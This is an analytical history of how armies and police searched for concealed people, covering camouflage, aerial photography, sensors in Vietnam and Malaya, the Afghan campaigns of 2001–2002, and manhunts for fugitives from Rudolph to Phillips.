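One photograph in the survey showed a carefully camouflaged communist base camp in Cambodia. Its builders had put the buildings under the trees, added vegetation and hidden the vehicle tracks. An observer could partly see five buildings with the naked eye, and interpreters who examined the camp in stereo found 16 more.

Stereoscopic viewing uses two overlapping photographs taken from different points on the flight path. The interpreter looks at one with each eye. Anything raised above the ground shifts between the two pictures by a slightly different amount from the ground itself, and the brain perceives the difference as depth. The extra shift is

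Δp = bh/(H − h)

where h is the object's height, H is the aircraft's height above the ground, and b is the shift of a point on the ground, measured on the print. For a roof 3 m high photographed from 3,000 m, with b equal to 90 mm, the extra shift is 0.09 mm, about the thickness of a sheet of paper. That is enough, under magnification, to make a flat roof stand out from the uneven leaves around it. The two cameras also look down through different gaps in the canopy, so one may catch a corner that the other misses.

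People looking with the naked eye had therefore found fewer than a quarter of the 21 buildings that interpreters eventually counted, and the interpreters may have missed others. But the builders had not hidden the camp, because anyone who spotted one building had a reason to study the area around it.

Some camouflage made its object easier to find because it had a pattern that nature doesn't produce. In August 1965 road crews in Laos tried to cover the exposed stretches of a new road with a trellis of poles and bamboo matting, topped with fresh branches and tall enough for a truck to pass underneath. The trellis hid the road surface, but from above its regular grid stood out against the forest and marked the exact route. Bushes that crews planted at even intervals along other roads had the same effect, which interpreters called "salt and pepper". Yet Puchalla found that trellises had hidden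 railway sidings and even entire trains.

Decoys often failed for similar reasons. At one airfield, the North Vietnamese painted fake bomb craters on the runway to make it look unusable, but interpreters noticed that the craters cast no shadows and had no depth in stereo images. Wooden MiG fighters at the same airfield looked convincing until someone compared their proportions with the shelters they stood in. Pilots passing at high speed had no time for such checks, and Puchalla thought crude dummies could draw them away from real targets. In 1964, gunboat crews fooled pilots by lighting smoke pots on deck to make their boats look already on fire.

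### Why interpreters found camps and missed soldiers

Puchalla's conclusions seem to conflict. He wrote that aerial photography seldom detected concentrations of communist troops directly, and did so only through surprise or when the situation was changing fast. But he also judged that the deception had "in general" failed, mainly because the photo interpreters were so zealous.

Both can be true because the interpreters mostly found things that stay in place, and they located troops by finding their housing. A barracks, a missile site or a road is still there when the film comes back, but the soldiers may have left. Johnson and colleagues found that intelligence officers knew the locations of many truck parks and way stations in Laos but generally had no adequate way to tell whether anyone was using them at the time. A strike on a known camp could therefore destroy huts without killing anyone.

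Puchalla's sample also favoured the interpreters, because he drew his examples from deceptions that photographs had revealed. Camps that nobody noticed could not appear among them, so the survey can show how interpreters saw through a disguise but not how often they did. The officers whom Johnson and colleagues questioned were less impressed. Those who had served in ground operations at the lower levels of command called the intelligence they received inadequate by nearly three to one. They most wanted to know where the enemy's units were.

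The objects differed as well, since a person on foot can accept far worse conditions than a radar can. Missiles and fuel trucks need roads, and radar works best with a clear horizon, so the North Vietnamese had to put much of their equipment where it was hard to hide. They hid it better when they accepted worse conditions. At one mountaintop radar site, they left no tracks because they brought everything in by helicopter, even a crane truck, and photo interpreters had difficulty finding the site.

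### The people sniffer

Cameras could not photograph people through leaves, so the US Army tried to detect them by smell instead. In 1965 General Electric developed a detector that soldiers called the people sniffer. It drew in air and mixed it with hydrochloric acid, which reacts with ammonia from sweat to form tiny solid particles. It then cooled the moist air so that fog formed around the particles, and measured the fog's density. It could also count particles already in the air, such as those in smoke, without the acid.

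The first version was a backpack with an air tube on the end of the soldier's rifle. It picked up the soldier's own smell and ticked loudly as he walked towards possible ambushes, according to Army Chemical Review, the professional magazine of the Army's chemical branch. The later version was carried by a helicopter that flew about 15 m above the trees, across the wind in strips about 90 m wide, with armed helicopters above and behind it. The operator noted the normal reading for the area and called out when the reading rose.

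Early publicity was enthusiastic. According to TIME's *Applied Science*, a news item about the backpack version, the device had proved able to locate hidden troops, and the Army had ordered it for dozens of units. Then in 1967 John Baldeschwieler, a Stanford scientist on a technical mission for the Army, ran what seems to have been the first field test with known releases of ammonia. He flew the sniffer over them and found that it responded at random. It was good at detecting smoke, however, and Johnson and colleagues cite controlled experiments in Florida in which it reliably detected fires and engine exhaust.

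A machine that detects smoke picks up farmers' cooking fires as well as guerrillas'. Smoke and other traces hung in the air for hours, so the operator could not tell an occupied camp from one that people had just left. The Viet Cong also deliberately caused false alarms by lighting fires and hanging up buckets of mud mixed with urine. They learned not to shoot at the helicopters, since gunfire gave away their position and produced more particles for the machine to detect. Some crews responded by fitting fake spray bars, so that the Viet Cong would mistake the helicopter for one spraying herbicide and open fire.

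Army Chemical Review, drawing on a 1969 report by the 25th Infantry Division, ranked the sniffer second only to sight as a reliable way to find enemy troops. Most of the officers and documents that Johnson and colleagues consulted rated it of limited use because it broke down often and gave too many false alarms. But the 9th Infantry Division reported excellent results when it sent the sniffer out with scout helicopters and gunships. The division could check each alarm within minutes, which probably mattered more than the sensor's accuracy.

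The evidence that the sniffer worked is also flawed. When dead soldiers or wrecked bunkers turned up where it had raised an alarm, crews took them as proof of success. But nobody counted the people it missed, and in an area full of bunkers, some would turn up near almost any alarm. In one case that Army Chemical Review counts as a success, a sniffer mission confirmed that North Vietnamese troops were massing near a base in the highlands. The helicopters used up all their ammunition and one came back badly damaged, but troops who shoot at an aircraft reveal themselves even without a sniffer.

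### Sensors on the Ho Chi Minh Trail

The most expensive attempt to see under the forest used sensors on the ground. North Vietnam supplied its forces in the south along the Ho Chi Minh Trail, a network of roads and paths through Laos. In 1966 scientists advising the Pentagon proposed scattering sensors along the trail, and Defense Secretary Robert McNamara approved the plan that September. The system in Laos became known as Igloo White.

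Aircraft dropped strings of sensors beside the roads. Some registered vibrations in the ground, and others picked up sound or the electrical noise of an engine's ignition. The sensors sent radio signals to an aircraft circling overhead, which relayed them to a centre at Nakhon Phanom in Thailand. Analysts there used the order and timing of the signals to work out which way something was moving and how fast. If two sensors 500 m apart respond 90 seconds apart, the object is travelling at 20 km/h and must be a vehicle. Soldiers walking at 4 km/h would take seven and a half minutes to cover that distance.

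Igloo White was built mainly to find trucks. The original plan also included sensors to detect people on foot, but in early 1968 Westmoreland diverted them to Khe Sanh, a besieged American base in South Vietnam. Soldiers who marched south along footpaths were therefore much less exposed to the system than truck drivers were.

The sensors worked fairly well against trucks. In a spring 1971 trial, about 80% of the signals from a new ignition detector matched those of sensors the operators already trusted, and the operators attributed about 8% to weather and lightning. Johnson and colleagues considered the network the best available measure of traffic on the trail and the only one that worked day and night in all weather. But the staff did not always know exactly where the sensors had landed, could not tell a truck from a tank or a towed gun, and had to allow for North Vietnamese countermeasures.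 In the most effective arrangement, the sensors detected a convoy, an observation aircraft confirmed it, and a gunship with its own night sensors found and attacked the vehicles. Sometimes the searchers located more trucks than the available aircraft could attack.

The number of trucks the aircraft destroyed was long disputed. For the dry season of 1970–71, the Air Force claimed more than 20,000 destroyed or damaged. This was more than American intelligence thought North Vietnam had operating in Laos, and daylight photographs showed far too few wrecks. Airmen joked that a Great Laotian Truck Eater came out at night and devoured them. The crews' claims were probably much too high, because trucks that gunships had hit and stopped could often be repaired. North Vietnam also moved enough through Laos to support a large offensive with tanks and heavy artillery in the spring of 1972.

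Reliance on machines sometimes made matters worse. Ground patrols had reported North Vietnamese tanks and heavy guns moving south before then. According to Johnson and colleagues, intelligence officers sometimes discounted such reports because no other source confirmed them, but the reports later proved true.

### The headquarters that nobody could find

American commanders' top target was the Central Office for South Vietnam (COSVN), the communist party headquarters that directed the war in the southern half of the country. Its offices and camps were spread out near the Cambodian border northwest of Saigon, and its staff moved when they had to.

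In February 1967, a month after Cedar Falls, 22 American and four South Vietnamese battalions began Operation Junction City by surrounding the forest where intelligence placed COSVN. Over almost three months, the troops counted more than 2,700 communist dead and found an underground film laboratory belonging to the headquarters' propaganda staff. COSVN's leaders escaped, and the headquarters moved its main camps into Cambodia, where American ground troops were not allowed to follow.

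Two years later the Americans thought they had found it again. A defector had described its location, and aerial photographs seemed to support him. On 18 March 1969, B-52s secretly bombed the site, just inside Cambodia. A small American-led team then flew in by helicopter to pick up dazed survivors. Soldiers in the surrounding forest opened fire almost at once and killed most of the team. The secret raids on Cambodia continued for 14 months, and the bombers dropped over 100,000 tons of bombs in more than 3,600 flights.

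Truong Nhu Tang, who lived in these camps as the Viet Cong's minister of justice, later wrote that none of the leaders there died in the raids between 1968 and 1970. He called this something of a miracle, but he also described how warnings reached them. Soviet trawlers in the Pacific reported bombers leaving Guam and Okinawa, while radar and agents watched for those based in Thailand. Headquarters worked out where the aircraft were heading and told people in the likely target area to move out sideways from the line of flight. Bombers from Guam took about five hours to arrive, enough time for a person walking 3 km/h along a forest path to cover 15 km. Three B-52s flying together usually bombed a strip about 1 km wide and 3 km long.

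Other leaks came from the American side. Johnson and colleagues found that US forces often gave the enemy warning because they had to clear ground operations, artillery fire and air strikes with South Vietnamese units or local officials. US forces also arranged some strikes over the radio in plain speech.

Radio fixes did not solve the problem, because communist units were commonly 4 to 6 km from their transmitters. A bomb strip centred on such a transmitter reaches at most about 1.6 km from it, so it would miss everyone at the headquarters. Patrol reports were also off by about 500 m on average, according to Johnson and colleagues, and planners sometimes laid the target strip beside the base or across it at a sharp angle.

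On 30 April 1970, President Richard Nixon announced on television that American and South Vietnamese troops were attacking the headquarters of the entire communist military operation in South Vietnam. In two months they captured more than 20,000 weapons and about 7,000 tons of rice, including the contents of a large depot that soldiers nicknamed the City. They did not capture the headquarters, the Central Office for South Vietnam (COSVN), whose leaders had begun moving deeper into Cambodia in March, after a coup in Phnom Penh brought to power a government hostile to them.

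Defenders of the bombing and the invasion could point to the lost supplies and the disruption of having to move, and Tang's account gives them some support. He described malaria, hunger and a terror of the bombers that left people shaking uncontrollably. The leadership still kept working, and in 1975 it helped direct the capture of Saigon. It had depended on an allied state's intelligence ships, a neighbouring country to retreat into, and agents among its enemies.

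### Malaya: clearings from the air, camps from informers

The guerrillas whom British forces fought in Malaya had far less help, with almost nothing coming from abroad. Most were ethnic Chinese, and their numbers peaked at about 8,000 in 1951. The Malayan Emergency began in June 1948, when the colonial government took emergency powers after communist attacks on planters, miners and officials, and it ended in July 1960. Jungle covered about four-fifths of the country.

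Aircraft had some early success in Malaya. In a series of attacks south of Kuala Lumpur in April 1949, the air force received credit for 37 of the 45 guerrillas killed. Michael Robinson, who flew 175 strikes over Malaya, said in a talk published in the Royal Air Force Historical Society's *Journal 21* (2000) that such results were rarely repeated. The guerrillas soon learned to hide better. Pilots had inaccurate maps and often knew only a target's distance and bearing from the edge of a patch of young forest. In 1951 the bombers dropped about 5,400 tonnes of bombs, mostly on jungle where planners believed guerrillas were present.

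Photographic aircraft had to avoid alerting the guerrillas, who might have moved if planes flew low. According to 81 Squadron's history *Post World War 2*, its Spitfires photographed suspected camps from 16,000 to 17,000 feet, about 5 km up.

Veterans disagree about what the bombing achieved. Brigadier Richard Clutterbuck, who wrote a history of the campaign, considered air strikes the least effective use of aircraft and thought they probably did more harm than good. Robinson accepted that air transport had mattered more but argued that bombing kept the guerrillas away from the jungle's edge, where they could have collected food and money from villagers. Neither claimed the bombing had killed many people after the first year or so.

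Aircraft became more useful as searchers once the guerrillas had to feed themselves. From 1950 the government moved about half a million Chinese squatters, many of whom had been supplying the guerrillas willingly or under threat, into fenced and guarded villages. *Resettlement and Food Control in Malaya* (Sunderland, 1964) describes how strict control of food, combined with military pressure, wore down the guerrillas' will to fight. Many retreated into deep jungle and planted vegetables. Pilots of light Auster aircraft repeatedly searched the forest for new clearings. Neat rows of vegetables were an obvious sign of guerrillas, because the jungle's aboriginal peoples planted less regularly. Helicopters sprayed some plots with herbicide, and bombers or patrols attacked others.

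The guerrillas adapted by making their plots smaller, scattering them and copying the aboriginal way of planting. Some relied on aboriginal communities to grow food for them, until the government built jungle forts, supplied by air, among those communities. Searchers who spotted a clearing couldn't be sure it belonged to guerrillas, and even if it did, the guerrillas might be sleeping several kilometres away. Losing a garden was still a hardship. One guerrilla who surrendered in 1954 recalled that his group fled after an attack on its plot, found government leaflets promising safe conduct, and a few days later heard an aircraft broadcasting an offer of good treatment. They all agreed to give up.

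Patrols that searched without good information took at least 1,800 man-hours on average for each contact with guerrillas, according to the Royal Air Force Historical Society. For a patrol of ten men active ten hours a day, that is at least 18 days per contact. Ambushes took only about 300 man-hours. They work best when soldiers know in advance which path the guerrillas will use, and by the later years this information usually came from the police.

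*The Malayan Emergency in Retrospect* (Komer, 1972), a study for the Pentagon by an official who had run the American pacification programme in Vietnam, found that most of the intelligence came from the Special Branch of the Malayan police and that the British used comparatively little airpower. Special Branch recruited informers among the villagers who carried food to the guerrillas. Komer also describes how the government paid rewards for surrender and made use of those who gave up. Roughly 2,700 guerrillas surrendered during the Emergency. A man who had left a camp that morning could lead soldiers back to it by night, name everyone in it and tell them where the others would go if they escaped.

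The most successful bombing of the later years relied on this kind of information. Aircraft had been flying over the jungle in the southern state of Johore for years before police intelligence located the camp of a guerrilla commander called Goh Peng Tuan. In February 1956, bombers killed him and more than a dozen of his followers.

The campaign took twelve years. At its height the government had 26 infantry battalions, 67,000 police and almost 300,000 part-time guards against those 8,000 guerrillas. About 500 were still at large when the campaign ended, most of them across the border in southern Thailand, where their leader, Chin Peng, had moved his headquarters in the early 1950s. No British aircraft or patrol ever found him. He made peace with the Malaysian government in 1989.

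## Hiding in mountains and remote country

In Vietnam and Malaya both sides changed their methods over many years, so it is hard to tell whether a search failed because of weak sensors or good hiding. Afghanistan is easier to interpret, because between October 2001 and March 2002 the United States searched with much the same satellites, aircraft and drones while the people it was looking for became much harder to find.

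### How the Taliban learned to hide

The United States began bombing Afghanistan on 7 October 2001 to destroy al-Qaeda and overthrow the Taliban, the Islamist movement that ruled most of the country and sheltered bin Laden. Later that month, small teams of American special forces joined the Northern Alliance, a coalition of Afghan factions that had been fighting the Taliban for years, and guided the bombers from the ground.

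Much of the evidence about what those teams could see comes from *Afghanistan and the Future of Warfare* (Biddle, 2002), written by a political scientist at the US Army War College. Biddle drew on interviews with 46 American participants, from sergeants to the general who commanded Operation Anaconda, the largest battle of the campaign. He also read official reports and inspected the Anaconda battlefield in April 2002.

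In the first weeks of the 2001 war in Afghanistan, Taliban soldiers dug in along ridge crests, where they stood out against the sky. They left tanks and guns in the open and came out to look at bomb craters while the Americans were still watching. Near the village of Bishqab on 21 October, a special forces team picked out targets 8 to 10 km away. Two weeks later at Ac'capruk, another team saw vehicles and heavy weapons on hillsides 4 to 5 km away. These teams watched from the ground, often looking across a valley at the side of a ridge. Aircraft and satellites had achieved less without them. Wills (2006), in *Airpower, Afghanistan, and the Future of Warfare*, an Air Force officer's case for relying more on airpower, concedes that the early air attacks were largely ineffective.

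The Taliban adapted quickly, and by 22 October some had smeared their vehicles with mud. On 5 November, at the hamlet of Bai Beche, defenders fought from trenches with overhead cover. The Americans knew where the trench system was but could not locate many of the positions inside it, and enough defenders survived two days of bombing to stop the first attack. Intelligence reports placed bunkers in a hillside near the town of Sholgerah, but repeated reconnaissance failed to find them. Special forces came across them while driving past after the battle.

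By December, al-Qaeda fighters on the road south of Kandahar, the Taliban stronghold, were hiding in culverts and burnt-out vehicles, and nobody noticed them until they opened fire. Others followed dry stream beds to within 100 to 200 m of American and allied positions before anyone saw them.

Some of the improvement came from better soldiers replacing worse ones, so the comparison is not perfectly controlled. Most of the men exposed in October were Afghan Taliban, many of them part-time soldiers with little training. From late October, foreign fighters, above all al-Qaeda's, did a growing share of the fighting, although they made up less than a quarter of the Taliban's forces. Bin Laden's camps had taught them roughly what a Western army teaches its recruits.

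Biddle also found signs that units learned. Those that had come under air attack took cover, while units elsewhere that had not yet been attacked repeated the old mistakes. On 18 November, almost two weeks after Bai Beche, a Taliban column in the south drove up an open road towards Tarin Kowt, and American aircraft destroyed much of it. However much of the change came from learning rather than replacement, the same searchers could see careless men at 8 km and miss careful ones at 200 m.

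### Tora Bora, December 2001

As the cities fell, the Taliban and al-Qaeda moved towards the mountains on the Pakistani border. Aircraft detected this movement easily. After the Taliban abandoned Kabul on 13 November, officers at the American air operations centre received repeated reports of thousands of vehicles leaving the city, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Operation Anaconda* (2005). Commanders restricted air strikes because the travellers might include civilians, whom the search had failed to distinguish from fighters.

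Bin Laden and a large group of followers went to Tora Bora, an area of caves and steep valleys in the White Mountains, a short walk from Pakistan. The attack on it lasted from 30 November to 17 December. Fewer than a hundred American and allied commandos took part, directing bombers that dropped more than 300 tonnes of explosives in four days in early December. Local Afghan militias were supposed to clear the caves and stop anyone leaving.

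The Americans had good reason to think bin Laden was at Tora Bora, because they had heard a voice on a captured al-Qaeda radio that their interpreters recognised as his. General Tommy Franks, who commanded the war, wrote in 2004 that he still did not know whether bin Laden had been there. The official history of the US Special Operations Command later concluded that bin Laden was there on several days between 9 and 14 December. Bin Laden wrote a will dated 14 December, apparently expecting to die.

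He left on foot at about that time, with a few companions. A US Senate committee concluded in 2009 that he had walked into Pakistan around 16 December, but prisoners at Guantánamo Bay said he first went north to the Afghan province of Kunar while most of his men headed for the border. Either way, the searchers lost him, and he lived among other people until 2011.

Several things helped the fighters escape. An Afghan commander agreed to a truce around 11 December so that al-Qaeda could surrender, but hardly anyone did. Wills reports allegations that militiamen took bribes for safe passage, and one man admitted guiding "20 important Arabs" into Pakistan. The militias had little reason to risk their lives, because their enemy, the Taliban, had already fallen and their commanders wanted to get back to Jalalabad to claim their share of power. American officials paid them, but the leader of the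 special forces team still repeatedly had to persuade Hazrat Ali, one of the main commanders, to stay in the fight.

American officers and analysts mostly blame the escape on a lack of troops. Kugler (2007), in *Operation Anaconda in Afghanistan*, a case study for the Pentagon, attributes it largely to a shortage of allied soldiers on the likely routes. Michael O'Hanlon, a defence analyst in Washington, estimated in 2002 that 1,000 to 3,000 American troops could have closed the 100 to 150 routes across the nearest 40 km of border. Spreading 3,000 soldiers over 150 routes would have put 20 on each, enough to keep six or seven awake at all times.

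Blocking a path is easier than searching a mountain, as British soldiers had found in Malaya. In winter, snow and cliffs force people onto relatively few tracks. In mid-December, Pakistani troops across the border caught a party of about thirty men from Tora Bora this way. American interrogators later believed that many of them were bin Laden's bodyguards.

Wills thought the critics underestimated the mountains. Much of the fighting took place above 3,000 m, and Colonel Mark Rosengard, the special forces' director of operations, doubted that any army's infantry could occupy and control Tora Bora. Watching the ways out would have been easier than controlling the whole area, but soldiers on high passes in December would have needed food, fuel and rescue, and helicopters were scarce. Wills also writes that US Marines turned down a chance to go, though other accounts say their commander in southern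 Afghanistan, James Mattis, asked to go and Franks refused.

Both failures mattered, though the shortage of troops probably mattered more. Informants and radio had located him well enough for the searchers to surround him if they had had enough troops. Aircraft could not make up for the missing troops, because they would have had to pick out one small party walking at night among fighters, villagers and smugglers, then hit it before it crossed the border. General Peter Pace, then the second-highest-ranking US military officer, said at the time that groups of 2, 3, 15 or 20 could be walking out.

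### Operation Anaconda, March 2002

American commanders wanted to avoid a second Tora Bora, so they decided to use their own infantry the next time. In January they began to get reports that al-Qaeda and Taliban fighters were gathering in the Shahikot Valley, about 130 km from Kabul. The valley floor is about 8 km long and 4 km wide and lies at 2,300 m, between ridges that rise to almost 3,200 m.

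Intelligence officers disagreed about how many people were there. Early reports ran as high as 1,000 foreign fighters, but experience had taught the planners to distrust such figures, and one officer spoke of "Taliban math". The final plan estimated fewer than 200, counting only the three villages that were the main objective. According to Kugler, a consensus had formed around 200 to 300 fighters, living among 800 to 1,000 villagers. Patrols that crept close to the valley in the two weeks before the battle saw only an occasional small group of people.

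There were in fact perhaps 700 to 1,000 fighters. The villages were almost deserted, and most of the fighters were in prepared positions on the surrounding ridges, with machine guns and mortars already aimed at the places where soldiers were likely to land. Some sources reported that the fighters had paid the villagers to leave. Local people had been bringing the fighters food.

The attack began on 2 March. An American gunship mistakenly fired on the Afghan force that was supposed to lead the attack, and the Afghans turned back. Helicopters landed about 200 American soldiers below the eastern ridge, some of them almost on top of a position that no one had seen. The soldiers came under fire from three sides.

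Biddle found that every available surveillance system had searched this battlefield of about 10 km by 10 km before the attack. Together they had detected fewer than half of the al-Qaeda positions that the Americans eventually identified, and most of the fire that hit the troops came from positions they did not know about. The true share detected may have been even smaller, since nobody could count positions that stayed hidden to the end. But the figure covers only positions, and there is no way to tell how many people were in the ones they missed.

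He published a photograph of one position, under an overhanging rock. It was taken from close by, but a reader still needs the arrow he added to see where the fighters were. The rock hid them from above, and the mountainside had many similar shadows and crevices. They also dug dummy positions to draw attention and bombs, avoided using their radios, and could send messages by runner. They moved between positions in small parties, dressed like local herdsmen.

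The worst losses came on 4 March, when seven Americans died on Takur Ghar, the highest peak. Commanders had tried to put a small lookout team there after a gunship crew examined the summit with night sensors and reported it clear. Fighters in bunkers on the summit hit the team's helicopter with a rocket-propelled grenade, and a Navy SEAL, Neil Roberts, fell out as it lurched away.

Sensors were much better at finding the fighters when they moved. On 5 March a Predator drone spotted vehicles and al-Qaeda fighters, apparently reinforcements, in a ravine at the southern end of the battlefield. Aircraft attacked them over the next few hours, and the controller reported that the aircraft had neutralised 200 to 300 people in the open. That figure is uncertain, as counts made from the air during a battle usually are.

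Aircraft dropped an average of more than 250 bombs a day for two weeks. American infantry found one al-Qaeda command post with five craters from large satellite-guided bombs around it and its garrison still alive and fighting. *Operation Anaconda*, another Pentagon study (Kugler, Baranick and Binnendijk, 2009), gives estimates of 50 to 500 fighters killed in the whole battle. If 700 to 1,000 were there, between 29% and 95% got away. They escaped even though American and allied troops had surrounded the valley to stop people from leaving, so soldiers on the exits at Tora Bora would not have guaranteed bin Laden's capture.

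### The airmen's reply

Air Force officers disputed the claim that the search had been as thorough as possible. Lieutenant General Michael Moseley, who commanded the air forces, learned of Anaconda on 23 February, five days before its planned start. He told the Air Force's historians that nobody had organised a full surveillance effort for it. He said that with enough notice he could have kept aircraft over the valley, out of the fighters' sight, and surveyed all of it. Earlier in the war, an infrared camera on a Global Hawk, a large high-altitude drone, had located men, animals and campfires elsewhere in Afghanistan.

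The record partly supports him. Commandos had been asking for more surveillance since early February, and around 25 February reconnaissance found some enemy locations, but the staff were sceptical of them. Still, the search did find many sites. According to Kugler and colleagues, Air Force records listed 22 gun emplacements and more than 40 caves used as hideouts, though the plan called for strikes on only 13 aim points among them. If all the listed sites are the positions Biddle counted as found, the battlefield held more than 120.

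A week of persistent surveillance would probably have found more, because men under a rock still have to fetch water and food. Biddle doubted this would work, because the fighters looked like herdsmen and he saw many such people on the ridges when he flew over in April. But the disguise would have been weaker in the Shahikot, because the villagers had gone and there were few innocent herdsmen to confuse with fighters.

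Moseley had a stake in the answer because critics blamed his aircraft for slow support during the battle. Both sides were also arguing about military spending. Biddle, writing for an Army institution, concluded that deep cuts to ground forces would be risky. Wills, writing at an Air Force school, argued that airpower now dominated, which would justify spending more on it.

Wills also objected that the evidence from concealment assumes sensors will not improve. He expected radar that sees through foliage, very small drones and other devices to gradually take away the hiders' advantage. This is a serious objection to any forecast based on 2002, and section 7 returns to it. Biddle's figures show forest and towns covering 26% of Somalia, and Wills argued that the other 74% may therefore be suitable for precision bombing.

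That matters for an army that has to cross the country, but a person hiding needs only one patch of cover within walking distance. Biddle gave the example of a 1944 battlefield in Normandy, where woods and buildings now cover 26% of the land, but more than 80% of the one-kilometre squares contain some of this cover. Almost anyone there could reach it in a few minutes.

The two sides also defined success differently. For Wills, airpower succeeded if it kept fighters deep in caves, cut off from their commanders and supplies, because the Americans could then advance. *Winning With Allies* (Andres, Wills and Griffith, 2005) made a similar case for combining a few special forces with local allies and bombers. In their account, about fifty American soldiers did what planners had thought would need 50,000. *Allies, Airpower, and Modern Warfare* (Biddle, 2005) replied that the method had worked only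 where the allies matched the enemy's skill and motivation. For a fugitive, being stuck in a cave is a problem only if he runs out of food or water.

Biddle thought the only sure way to locate concealed enemies was to send soldiers towards something they had to defend, so that they would reveal their positions by shooting. Soldiers found most of the al-Qaeda positions at Anaconda this way. People who are only trying to stay alive don't have to defend anything, so they can let the soldiers walk past.

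### Eric Rudolph in North Carolina, 1998–2003

Eric Rudolph hid alone and had no ground to defend. He was an American extremist who bombed the 1996 Atlanta Olympics, a gay bar and two abortion clinics, killing two people and injuring more than a hundred. After his last bombing, in Birmingham, Alabama, on 29 January 1998, a witness saw him walk away and helped the police get his truck's licence plate number. When he heard on the news that the police were looking for him, he collected supplies and went into the mountains of western North Carolina, where he had lived since his teens. Hunters found the truck in the woods about a week later.

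At its height the search involved about 200 federal agents, along with dogs, trackers and helicopters with infrared cameras. The government offered a reward of $1 million. The Nantahala National Forest, where much of the search took place, covers over 2,000 km² of steep woodland with caves and old mines. In summer the leaves hide the ground from above. Deer and bears look much like people on an infrared camera.

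The best lead came from Rudolph's need for food. In July 1998 he visited George Nordmann, an acquaintance who owned a health food shop, and asked for help. Nordmann refused. Rudolph came back, took about 34 kg of food and Nordmann's truck, and left $500. Nordmann waited a couple of days before telling the police, which gave Rudolph time to disappear again. If all the food was dry grain and beans, it would have fed one man for about seven weeks at 2,500 calories a day.

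Rudolph later described how he lived after that. He ate acorns and salamanders at first, and shot deer and other game. Then he began coming into the valleys at night to take vegetables from gardens, grain from farm silos and food from the bins behind shops and restaurants. He buried the grain in containers in the forest. He had several camps, one of them in the hills beside the small town of Murphy.

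Some local people sympathised with him, and a few wore T-shirts urging him to run. When police saw him, he was clean-shaven and in reasonable health, which made many people suspect that someone had sheltered him. He denied it, and prosecutors never charged anyone with sheltering him. His detailed account of stealing food makes his denial plausible, but he also had reason to protect anyone who had helped.

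By 2000 the government had reduced the search to a small team. Early on 31 May 2003, Jeffrey Postell, a 21-year-old policeman in his first year on the job, saw a man crouching behind a supermarket in Murphy, took him for a burglar and arrested him. The man gave a false name, but another officer thought he looked like Rudolph. Rudolph had been looking for food in the rubbish.

The helicopters searched for Rudolph mainly in the woods, but he spent part of his time on the edge of a town. He would have been harder to find if he had stayed deep in the forest, but he would have had less to eat.

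### Joseph Kony in central Africa, from 2008

Kony had followers to find his food and a far larger area to move in. He leads the Lord's Resistance Army, a rebel group that began in northern Uganda in the late 1980s and has kidnapped tens of thousands of people, many of them children. The International Criminal Court issued a warrant for his arrest in 2005. In December 2008 the Ugandan army, with American intelligence and fuel, bombed his camps in the Garamba forest of north-eastern Congo. Fog delayed the attack, and Kony had left by the time the aircraft arrived. Over the next few weeks his men killed hundreds of Congolese villagers.

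In October 2011 President Barack Obama sent about 100 military advisers to help Ugandan and other African troops catch Joseph Kony. Aircraft with infrared and video cameras flew from Entebbe in Uganda, and in 2014 the United States added CV-22 Ospreys, which take off like helicopters and fly like aeroplanes, to move troops quickly. The American effort cost almost $800 million.

The search covered parts of Congo, South Sudan and the Central African Republic, an area of roughly 400,000 km², about the size of California. One aircraft sweeping a strip 2 km wide at 300 km/h for eight hours a day would cover 4,800 km² a day and need 83 days to search the whole area once. By then, a group walking 20 km a day could be anywhere in the region. This assumes the camera can see through the forest, which it often cannot.

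The rebels were hard to locate because they split into small groups, walked long distances and often waded along streams to hide their tracks. Kony largely gave up radios and satellite phones and sent messengers instead. Villagers used high-frequency radio to report raids, so the searchers learned where the rebels had been.

They lived by looting villages, hunting and gathering wild yams. People who escaped said Kony also had his followers kill elephants in Garamba and carry the ivory north to trade for supplies. Sudanese officers had armed him in the 1990s, when Sudan and Uganda were supporting each other's rebels. From about 2010 he spent long periods in or near Kafia Kingi, a disputed border area under Sudanese control, where his followers could grow crops and trade. Satellite pictures showed what appeared to be his camps there, but the Ugandan troops had no permission to enter the area.

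Aircraft were more useful for persuading Joseph Kony's followers to leave than for finding him. They dropped leaflets and flew over the forest with loudspeakers, playing messages from former fighters and relatives that promised safe treatment. Many people left, and in January 2015 Dominic Ongwen, one of Kony's senior commanders, surrendered in the Central African Republic. The International Criminal Court later sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

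The United States and Uganda ended the search in 2017 without catching Kony, though they had destroyed most of his organisation. American officers said he had fewer than 100 fighters left and no longer posed much of a threat. He was still at large in November 2025, when judges at the International Criminal Court confirmed 39 charges against him in his absence.

### Tom Phillips in New Zealand, 2021–2025

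Phillips hid with three children for almost four years in a wealthy country with an effective police force. He came from a farming family near Marokopa, a tiny settlement on the west coast of the North Island, and knew the steep, wet bush behind it. In September 2021 he vanished with the children, leaving his truck on a beach where the waves could reach it. Police, volunteers, helicopters and drones searched land and sea. After 17 days he walked back to the family farm and said they had been camping.

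In December 2021 he disappeared again with the children, the eldest of whom was eight. He did not have legal custody of them. Police did little at the start because the first search had been expensive and embarrassing, and they soon suspected that he was hiding on purpose. In January 2022 he missed a court hearing about the cost of the first search.

The family lived in camps in dense bush. Phillips knew how to hunt, but he also depended on shops, farms and other people's vehicles. Police accused him of robbing a bank in Te Kūiti in May 2023 with a smaller accomplice. That year witnesses also saw him driving a stolen pickup truck, and he wore a mask into hardware shops to buy supplies with cash. Police believed local people were helping him, and in 2024 they offered NZ$80,000 for information.

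In October 2024 pig hunters filmed Phillips and the children crossing farmland in camouflage clothing. It was the best lead the police had received in nearly three years. Helicopters and officers searched the area for three days and found nothing. Someone with a child can walk only a few kilometres an hour, but dense bush began close to where the hunters had seen them.

At about 2.30 am on 8 September 2025, a member of the public reported a burglary at a farm supplies shop in the village of Piopio. Police laid spikes across a road they expected the burglars to take towards Marokopa. A quad bike carrying Phillips and one of the children hit the spikes. Phillips shot the first officer to arrive, badly wounding him, and a second officer shot Phillips dead. The child gave police information that helped them find the other two children that afternoon, alone at a campsite about 2 km away.

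He had kept a camp hidden for longer than most of the soldiers in this section had, but he left it to rob shops that had alarms, cameras and neighbours. Without those robberies, he would have needed more from whoever was helping him.

### Three searches in 2025

Police in 2025 had cheap drones with heat cameras, which Rudolph's pursuers did not, but they still had trouble finding fugitives on foot. In Arkansas, Grant Hardin, a former police chief serving sentences for murder and rape, escaped from prison on 25 May. Searchers used helicopters, drones and dogs in the wooded hills of the Ozarks. They caught him on 6 June about 2.4 km from the prison, after dogs picked up his scent. He said he had lived on food smuggled out of the prison, along with berries, birds' eggs and ants, and had planned to hide for six months. That plan was probably optimistic on such a diet.

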